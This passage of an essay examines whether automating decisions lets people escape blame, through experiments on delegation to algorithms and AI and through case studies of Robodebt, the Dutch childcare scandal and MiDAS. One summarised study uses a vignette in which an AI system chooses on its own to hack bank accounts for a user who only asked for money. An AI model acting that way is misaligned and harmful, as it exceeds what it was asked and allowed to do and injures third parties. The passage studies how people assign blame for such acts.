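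Giving reviewers real control can also be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica this would be an "administrative hassle". In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Proper review would therefore have cost more than it saved. But Cigna also had the cheap option of continuing to pay every claim for this test without review.

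Review is easier to afford when each case involves more money. Suppose the benefits agency sends 100,000 demands a year for £2,400 each, and one in five is false. Raising the review time per case from 8 minutes to 40 would take about 33 more caseworkers, if each works 1,600 hours a year. At £40,000 a year each, they would cost about £1.3 million, or £13 per demand.

Longer reviews wouldn't let a caseworker fix the cause of the errors, so it may be better to give a few reviewers fewer cases and more authority. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on each of 12 randomly chosen cases a day could find about 12 false demands in a week. If three-quarters of the errors involve people who have just changed jobs, as with the learned model, about 9 of those 12 would be demands to job-changers. With the authority to suspend all such demands until someone found the cause, she could prevent thousands of errors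 that she would never have time to catch individually. It would then be fair to ask her how she used that authority, and the manager would have to answer for the demands that nobody checked.

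## Whether handing a decision to a machine lowers blame

A manager who automates to avoid blame expects people to judge him less harshly because a machine took part. Elish expects people to blame whichever human was closest to the machine. Researchers can test both predictions by describing a bad outcome to people and varying which people or machines helped cause it.

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three questions: whom observers call responsible, whom they punish, and whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. The answers can differ, since an observer may call a manager responsible but refuse to spend her own money to punish him, and a manager may cheat through a machine even if nobody would blame him less for using it.

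### Whom people punish

Blame can shift when one person delegates a decision to another. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) summarises a study by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in which people who suffered from a decision blamed the person who carried it out, not the person responsible for making it. Later experiments found that this could happen even when the delegate had no real power.

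*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. At a German university, 149 people spent up to five minutes on ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if a stranger got a bonus. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and set the amounts in advance for success and failure, with and without delegation.

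In the machine group, strangers gave choosers an average of €0.85 when they relied on their own work and failed, and €1.30 when the algorithm failed on their behalf. The difference of €0.44 is about a quarter of a standard deviation and statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the human group, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.559). "Escaping punishment" therefore means getting a bigger tip after a failure, since nobody lost money on average. After a success, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

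Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. They don't report the test this conclusion needs, which would compare the €0.44 difference with the €0.10 difference. Working back from their p-values gives a gap of about €0.35 between the two differences, with a standard error of about €0.27. A gap that large would turn up roughly one time in five even if strangers treated both kinds of delegate alike. The experiment is decent evidence that people who fail are punished less if they used a machine than if they acted alone, but weak evidence that a machine protects them better than a human delegate would.

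Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who received advice but made the decision themselves. Sixty participants could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, to choose either the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged them. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

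Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.34, about a fifth less, if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Evaluators were therefore somewhat more lenient when people had followed selfish advice, but they spent about the same whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35). With this sample, the study would very probably have detected a difference of one point.

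The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant that the adviser bore all of it. When someone followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 to human advisers and 35.7 to the AI. So they considered people slightly more responsible after AI advice, but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues treat this measure as exploratory, and two points in 100 may be too small a difference to make anyone pay for more punishment. The scale also made evaluators think about the adviser, whereas they could only punish the decision-maker.

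### Whom people call responsible

Legal scholars have worried that a judge can follow a risk score and shift the blame onto it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others she follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

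In the first experiment, 2,765 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge. They blamed a judge who received the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale if the judge followed the advice and about 6% if the judge rejected it. The effects of the different kinds of advice were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the two algorithm conditions with 1,423 new people, neither effect was statistically significant. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

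One possible reason is that people thought the judge had abdicated her duty. In the second experiment, when she had agreed with the algorithm, respondents were more likely to say that she should have relied on her own judgement, and those who said so blamed her more. Ozer and colleagues warn that this explanation isn't very robust. Their scenario also covers only one kind of mistake, releasing someone dangerous. A false demand for £2,400 is more like jailing someone unnecessarily, and people may judge that kind of mistake differently.

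A person may even get more blame for a team's mistake when their teammate is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments, with 296 to 602 participants each, using a story about a two-member team that processes bank loans. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it is unclear which member caused it. Participants rated one human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale, and gave that person 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, an effect of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations.

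This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. In one experiment they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one, although they had no reason to think they had done anything wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy than people. They didn't preregister the experiments, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis beforehand, but the effect appeared in all four.

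The result changes when people know that the AI chose to do harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts for its user. The main comparison had about 160 participants, who rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user 87 and the AI 47, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations in the other direction. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings.

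But blame depends on more than who acts last. In another experiment, a human who obeyed an AI's order to hack the accounts got far more blame than an AI that obeyed the same order. Participants seem to have assumed that a person could refuse.

The findings on longer chains matter more for organisations. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. When they instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The task didn't force this drop, because participants didn't have to divide a fixed total of blame. A benefits manager who asks for "10% more recoveries" and leaves the method to a vendor with two subcontractors might therefore get less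 blame than one who specifies the method himself. This extrapolates from a story about a bank thief, but it fits the problem of many hands.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

A court can't order software to pay compensation, so jurors who would like to blame the software have to blame someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom people blame instead, with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. In one, an author's confidential manuscript leaks after an editor gives it to an AI system. In another, an AI system deletes a business's files.

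The jurors in this study divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that offers the AI system (the deployer), the person who prompts it (the user) and the AI system itself. A benefits agency that buys a score would be closer to the user, and its vendor closer to the deployer.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties.

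Three jurors initially divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each then reallocated the AI's 15% differently.

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| The deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
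| The other shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The victim and the user gain, the deployer loses | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In the proportional version, dividing each remaining share by their total of 85% gives the deployer 47% (40 ÷ 85), the user 41% (35 ÷ 85) and the victim 12% (10 ÷ 85).

Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000, her own fault reduces her compensation, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the editor has no money, the author collects $55,000 when the deployer takes the AI's whole share, $47,000 when the shares grow in proportion, and $30,000 in the last case.

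Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it against both rules in the table. If the deployer should take the AI's whole share, the juror who scaled everything up leaked 8 points, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. If proportional scaling is the right standard, that juror leaked nothing, but the juror in the last row still leaked about 17 points, because the deployer ended up with 30% instead of 47%. The researchers ignored very small changes to allow for rounding.

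Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the usable judgements. By the standard that the deployer should absorb all of that blame, it leaked in 71 of the 97 (73%). It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

Which figure to use depends on who should answer for the machine. One could treat the AI like a bankrupt or immune defendant, in which case American courts usually scale up the remaining shares. Unlike such a defendant, though, the AI is something the deployer built or sells. If it is more like the deployer's employee, the law would normally add its whole share to the deployer's. That comparison seems closer for a company that trains and runs its own system, and it favours the 73%. The 27% is harder to dispute, because in those cases the deployer's share fell even relative to the other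 two.

Some of this shift may have nothing to do with the AI. People change their minds when asked the same question twice, and no group of jurors divided the fault a second time with the AI still available to blame. Such a group would show how much of the shift was ordinary second thoughts. Most jurors also never blamed the AI, so they had no AI blame to reassign.

In a final round, the researchers explained how the law turns fault into money and gave jurors a calculator that updated as they typed. Some jurors learned about rules with a threshold, such as one that denies the victim any compensation if she is even slightly at fault. Jurors could have adjusted their findings so that she was compensated, but only 10 of 258 judgements under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The jurors who crossed it and explained why mostly offered new facts or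 arguments, and none mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it could have to pay for everyone, on the assumption that it had promised the manuscript would be safe.

The study suggests that an agency hoping to avoid blame by using software would only partly succeed. Some people will put part of the blame on the software at first. If they then have to choose among people and organisations, they may shift some of that blame back to the agency and some to the claimant.

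### Whether people cheat more through a machine

Even if handing a decision to a machine doesn't reduce blame much, it may make it easier to do something wrong. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Köbis and colleagues asked participants to watch die rolls and report the results, with more pay for higher numbers. Participants could report the rolls themselves or let an algorithm do it.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, describe the results of a 2024 version of that study. People over-reported more when they delegated, and how much more depended on how they instructed the algorithm. Dishonesty was 24% when they had to write an explicit rule for every roll, such as "if it's a 2, report a 6". It rose to 52% when they chose a set of examples for the algorithm to learn from, and to 83% when they only moved a slider between "maximize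 accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The slider lets someone ask for money without explicitly telling the algorithm to lie. But it differs from the written rules in other ways too, so Engelmann and colleagues changed two things about the slider itself. Half of their 788 participants could see a table of what the algorithm would report at each of the slider's seven settings. Separately, half saw the ends of the slider relabelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

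Showing people a table of what the algorithm would do made no significant difference. The average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, where 7 meant maximum cheating. People used the table, trying more than seven settings on average before they chose. The blunter labels lowered the average from 4.80 to 3.56, a medium-sized effect (f = 0.29). The share who chose full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who chose maximum cheating fell from 31% to 20%.

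This experiment required everyone to use the algorithm, so it can't show whether delegation itself causes cheating, and nobody could gain more than 25p by lying. Still, it raises a doubt about transparency as a remedy. The benefits manager may know exactly how many false demands each threshold produces and still choose 70. He might choose 80 if the control on his screen were labelled "accept more false demands" instead of "recover more money".

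The slider may only make it easier for people to think well of themselves, so none of this shows that they cheat through machines to avoid blame from others.

### Whether managers want a machine to blame

If managers automate to protect themselves, they should rely on a machine most when they can blame it. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager forecast next year's sales of walking aids, starting from a recommendation by a human marketing expert or an AI. The recommendation was poor, and the managers earned more if they corrected it. If the final forecast was off by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification.

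Some managers did not have to justify a recommendation if they left it unchanged, however wrong it was. When the recommendation came from the human expert, these managers changed the forecast by 2.76% on average, compared with 5.05% for managers without the exemption. They accepted more of the bad advice, and their forecasts were somewhat less accurate. When the recommendation came from the AI, the exemption had no such effect, and the average changes were 5.99% with it and 5.18% without it.

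So these managers were willing to give up accuracy to protect themselves, but mainly when a person could take the blame. The difference between the human and the AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and one of the groups had only 23 managers. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI also relied on it more. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their superiors would accept an AI as a scapegoat. If so, a chatbot that gives polite explanations might protect managers from blame better than a system that only gives a score.

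Maasland and Weißmüller found no clear evidence for their hypothesis that people hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm more often than pleasant ones. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine running a company's IT department and to predict how well its software engineers would perform. The predictions would decide either whom to promote or whom to dismiss. Of those choosing dismissals, 25% let the algorithm predict, compared with 21% of those choosing promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

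Confidence in the algorithm's accuracy mattered more. About 30% of participants delegated to the algorithm when they hadn't seen it work, but only 15% did after seeing it make some mistakes in practice rounds, even though its forecasts were about as good as people's. This is weak evidence about real dismissals, because the engineers were imaginary and nobody would be angry about the decision.

People in Feier and colleagues' experiment also didn't seem to delegate in order to avoid blame. They handed the task to the algorithm 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.28). The best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong. Together with the interviews about COMPAS in Wisconsin, this makes it doubtful that most people who delegate to software do so mainly to avoid blame. But none of these experiments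 recruited officials who were buying a system, and even a few officials who buy one to avoid blame could do a lot of harm.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between the studies is whether the human handed over the decision or only took advice. Feier's participants let the algorithm's work replace their own, and strangers treated them more leniently. Ozer's judge took advice but made the decision herself, and got no leniency. A caseworker who approves each demand is more like the judge, while a manager who lets software send the demands is more like Feier's participants. But the difference in leniency could also arise because a judge's office requires her to decide, whereas nobody has a duty to solve logic puzzles in person. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same official either take an algorithm's advice or hand the case over to it.

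Whether a machine appears to lower blame also depends on whether it is compared with deciding alone or with a human adviser. Leib's evaluators were more lenient towards selfish people who had followed selfish advice, so a study that compared only AI advice with no advice would have found that AI reduces punishment. Leib's study also included human advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

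The loan-team and bank-hack results may conflict because participants knew different things about the cause. Participants who read that the AI itself chose to hack the accounts blamed it more than they blamed the user. When nobody could tell who had caused the lending mistake, having an AI on the team raised the blame on the human. Real cases often start with the cause unknown, because an investigation takes months. The human reviewer may therefore be most exposed to blame early on, as Elish predicted for accidents.

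The way researchers measure blame can also produce a shift. If jurors must divide 100% of the blame, any share they give the AI leaves less for the other parties. Ozer's respondents rated each party separately, so they could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge less. Courts that apportion damages divide a fixed total, as in the jury study, but newspapers and voters can blame as many people as they like.

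In all of the experiments, the researchers told every observer who had decided, who or what had helped, and what went wrong. Accountability sinks depend on people not knowing these things. The claimant who gets a letter demanding £2,400 knows none of them, and she can't blame the manager for his threshold of 70 if she has never heard of either. Automation could protect him by keeping her from finding out, even if it had no effect on people who know the facts.

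### What a field study would have to measure

In a study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, cited by Ozer and colleagues, Albright found that judges became about 50% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases when a risk tool recommended leniency. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they turned out to be wrong. The study shows that the recommendations changed judges' decisions, but it doesn't show whether anyone blamed the judges less. If Ozer's results hold outside surveys, the judges may have expected protection from blame that they didn't have.

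A benefits agency could learn more by introducing its score in half of its offices, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. Staff would have to recheck a random sample of demands from both groups to see how many were false. Otherwise, an increase in complaints might only mean that the software made more mistakes.

The agency would also have to record how many of the wronged claimants complained, whom they named, and whether they knew that software was involved. Suppose each set of offices sends 1,000 false demands. Without the software, 200 people complain and 20 of them name the manager. With it, 100 complain and 10 name the manager. A survey of complainants would show no shift in blame, because 10% name the manager in both cases, even though half as many people name him when the software is used.

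Complaints are also only a small part of the consequences that blame can have for someone. Researchers would need to follow each case to its end and record whom the agency disciplined, who had to explain the error to a tribunal or to parliament, and who paid. To learn about motives, they would have to ask managers before the rollout how much blame they expected in each set of offices, and check whether those who expected the software to protect them most were also the keenest to have it.

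## Welfare: whether diffusion was designed, and who answered for the harm

The participants in those experiments were told who had decided what. In a real welfare scheme, finding out can take years and a public inquiry, but the documents an inquiry collects sometimes show whether officials meant to keep blame away from themselves. Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, and Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS are unusually well documented. Fixed rules produced the false debts in Australia and Michigan. The Dutch tax authority used a learned model, but only to choose whom to check.

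### How Robodebt turned irregular pay into debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only the figures employers report, sometimes a single total for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, spread that total evenly over the fortnights. Where the average exceeded the earnings a person had reported, it treated the difference as undeclared income.

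Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides her pay by the 26 fortnights of the financial year:

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500.

The software therefore treats her as having earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplification of the real rules), the software calculates that the department overpaid her by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt added, she gets a bill for A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

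Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. It would even have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, because the average would then have covered only the months before her claim. But employers only had to report the financial year.

Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They looked through each file, contacted the recipient and asked employers for details. The new plan called for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

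The department could do this because it had handed the compliance officer's work to recipients. They now had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, the software averaged their income. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. Its staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

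### The warnings

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. The table draws on the Royal Commission's overview and on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| When | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the legislation | Social Services officials, and managers at Human Services by January 2015 | Human Services removes references to averaging from its draft |
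| 2014 | An analysis finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from those worked out by hand | Human Services | Work on the proposal speeds up |
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots don't respond | Managers at Human Services | A draft brief for the head of the department goes no further |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor reports that staff can't investigate discrepancies properly | Her superiors, then the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell | Campbell fails to engage with her concerns |
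| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service writes that averaging produces wrong debts | Alan Tudge, Minister for Human Services | Tudge fixes some practical problems and keeps averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member finds that averaging is not enough evidence for a debt | The department's appeals branch, and its chief lawyer by May | The department neither appeals nor changes its method |
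| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise, in draft, that averaging is not permissible | Social Services | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone can't establish a debt | The government | A minister announces the end of the practice in November |

In early 2015, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, passed legal objections from Social Services to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then produced a draft of the brief that no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation. Social Services got the warning about legislation back into the brief, and on 20 February the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on changing the law. Eleven days later, the proposal drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and that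 the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

Officials had a reason to avoid legislation. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. The government expected the reviews to save about A$1.1 billion.

### How the scheme survived its defeats

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won because averaging did not prove what they had earned. Human Services recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. Its agreement with Social Services required it to refer decisions that raised significant legal questions, so that the two could consider an appeal, but it didn't refer these rulings.

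Losing at the tribunal's first tier suited the department better than appealing, because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, decided against the department in 2017, and the public did not hear about it. A claimant who won got her money back, but the next person had no way of knowing about her win and so could not use it. This is the broken feedback that Davies describes, except that the department had the information and chose not to use it.

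The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began his own inquiry in January 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion but at first withheld the 2014 advice. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the legislation, and ministers cited his report for the next two years whenever someone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

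The department tried the same approach in the Federal Court. In March 2019, government lawyers told the department that its case against one recipient, Madeleine Masterton, was weak. It recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge ruled on averaging. But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, whose advice led the government to settle a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a public declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

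Robodebt had most of the forums that Bovens lists, including a tribunal, an ombudsman, the courts, parliament and a hostile press. Each depended on the departments for information, action or both.

### Lies, ignorance or both

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement with the victims in June 2021, he called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to believe it was "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. He had far less evidence than the Royal Commission, which later obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

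The Royal Commission's 2023 report found "dishonesty and collusion". It concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The commission referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the body's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the case was reopened under other people.

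The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared Campbell, Morrison and two other officials of corruption, but agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

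The investigators' account of what people believed is more complicated than the Royal Commission's. Human Services had for years averaged income as a last resort, after an officer had searched for better evidence. Two of the staff who developed Robodebt honestly thought that letting software average income without that search was the same in principle. The investigators suspected that Withnell may have thought so too. If they are right, he lied to get past an objection he believed was mistaken, which is different from knowingly building an illegal scheme.

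They blamed his conduct partly on his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable, and pressure from Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above him, to deliver the savings. Nobody had properly involved the department's lawyers. These failings are common in rushed organisations, and none required a plan to spread the blame.

The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he was not entitled to rely on a Cabinet proposal that contradicted the brief he had signed a month earlier. The anti-corruption investigators replied that it was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, that ministers on the budget committee met for hours at a time over several weeks, and that they mostly worked from the finance department's summaries. They argued that if he had asked, officials would have told him that Social Services now understood the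 scheme better and was satisfied.

That is probably true, but the answer would have come from officials whom Withnell had misled. It also means a minister can take a proposal to Cabinet, have a warning about its legality on file, and not be at fault for failing to notice that the warning has gone. Everyone in this chain was relying on someone else's signature, so Thompson's proposal to make someone responsible in advance for spotting such defects would have helped.

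In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the findings showed that his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging "was not untrue". The investigators did find that the practice had existed, but they expressly left open whether anyone had told him about it before Cabinet approved the scheme.

### Who paid for Robodebt

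The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion in debts. The settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 included only A$112 million in compensation. SBS puts the whole settlement at A$1.8 billion, but most of that was money the government had already agreed to repay or stop demanding. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers funded all of it, although the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save them A$1.7 billion.

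The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It found that when the press reported one of these deaths, Campbell and Golightly were mainly concerned with distancing the death from the scheme.

Individual officials lost much less. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, for 13. Some of Leon's breaches were for acting too slowly after the Solicitor-General had given his advice, even though the scheme ended while she was in charge. Most of the 12 had already left government, so they could no longer be fined or demoted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former officials and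 agency heads could at least face a formal disciplinary finding.

Withnell and Wilson had both retired by the time of the corruption findings. The investigators did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because the two officials' key admissions to the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial. The power to compel officials to explain themselves therefore made it harder to punish them. The government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, announced that all the investigations were complete.

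### The Dutch scandal: a rule, a model and the courts

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle up with the tax authority afterwards. They pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, if a parent could not prove she had paid all of her share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the mother owes €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,800. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit in line with the missing €200, and she would repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. That rule caused most of the financial damage, and applying it did not require an algorithm.

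The authority used the learned model at an earlier stage. From 2013 the model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and staff checking an application could not see why it had scored highly. The model therefore helped decide who would be exposed to the rule, and it exposed non-Dutch nationals more often. Other families came under suspicion without the model. In one case, officials investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers as a group.

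When parents went to court, the judges agreed with the tax authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the legislation required full repayment. In October 2019 it reinterpreted the legislation to allow proportionate repayment, and in its own 2021 review it admitted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. In the Australian case, the tribunal told the department that it was wrong and the department ignored the ruling. The Dutch court instead turned a harsh administrative practice into settled law, which meant that an official who followed the rule could truthfully say that the court had approved it.

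The authority received warnings in 2017. In March, an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, told managers that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the Eindhoven parents. They set her memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the parents and also recommended compensation. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely.

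The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the legislation and demanded a crackdown after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), also found that all three branches of the state had failed. Blaming so many institutions was accurate, but it made it easier for each to describe its own part as small.

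Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but he won the election two months later and remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for an illegal blacklist. Because the authority is part of the finance ministry, the state in effect paid these fines to itself.

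Compensation has been much more expensive. The government pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. By 2025 about 69,000 people had applied and it had recognised more than 40,000, which comes to at least €1.2 billion before any payment for larger losses. The government set aside about €500 million in 2020, and the expected cost of the whole operation has since passed €5 billion. Much of that pays for working out, file by file, what happened to each family.

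### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. The software applied fixed rules. One of them, much like Robodebt's, could take the wages an employer reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks.

A worker might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then be laid off. MiDAS spread her pay over all 13 weeks, at $400 a week, so she appeared to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. It sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. If she had received $2,700 in benefits, she had to repay it along with a penalty of four times that amount, a total of $13,500 before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax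 refunds.

Michigan treated workers who ignored the letter more harshly than Robodebt treated Australians who did the same. Robodebt gave them a debt, but Michigan decided they had committed fraud, even though fraud requires intent and a failure to reply can't establish it.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, after a federal lawsuit. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% were wrong. A wider review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Together these come to about 44,000 false accusations. Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

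Because Michigan never held an inquiry like Australia's, much less is known about what its managers believed. They had a financial reason not to look closely, since the penalties went into a fund the agency could spend, and the fund grew enormously. But this incentive doesn't show that they decided to ignore errors. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, was moved to another post in 2017.

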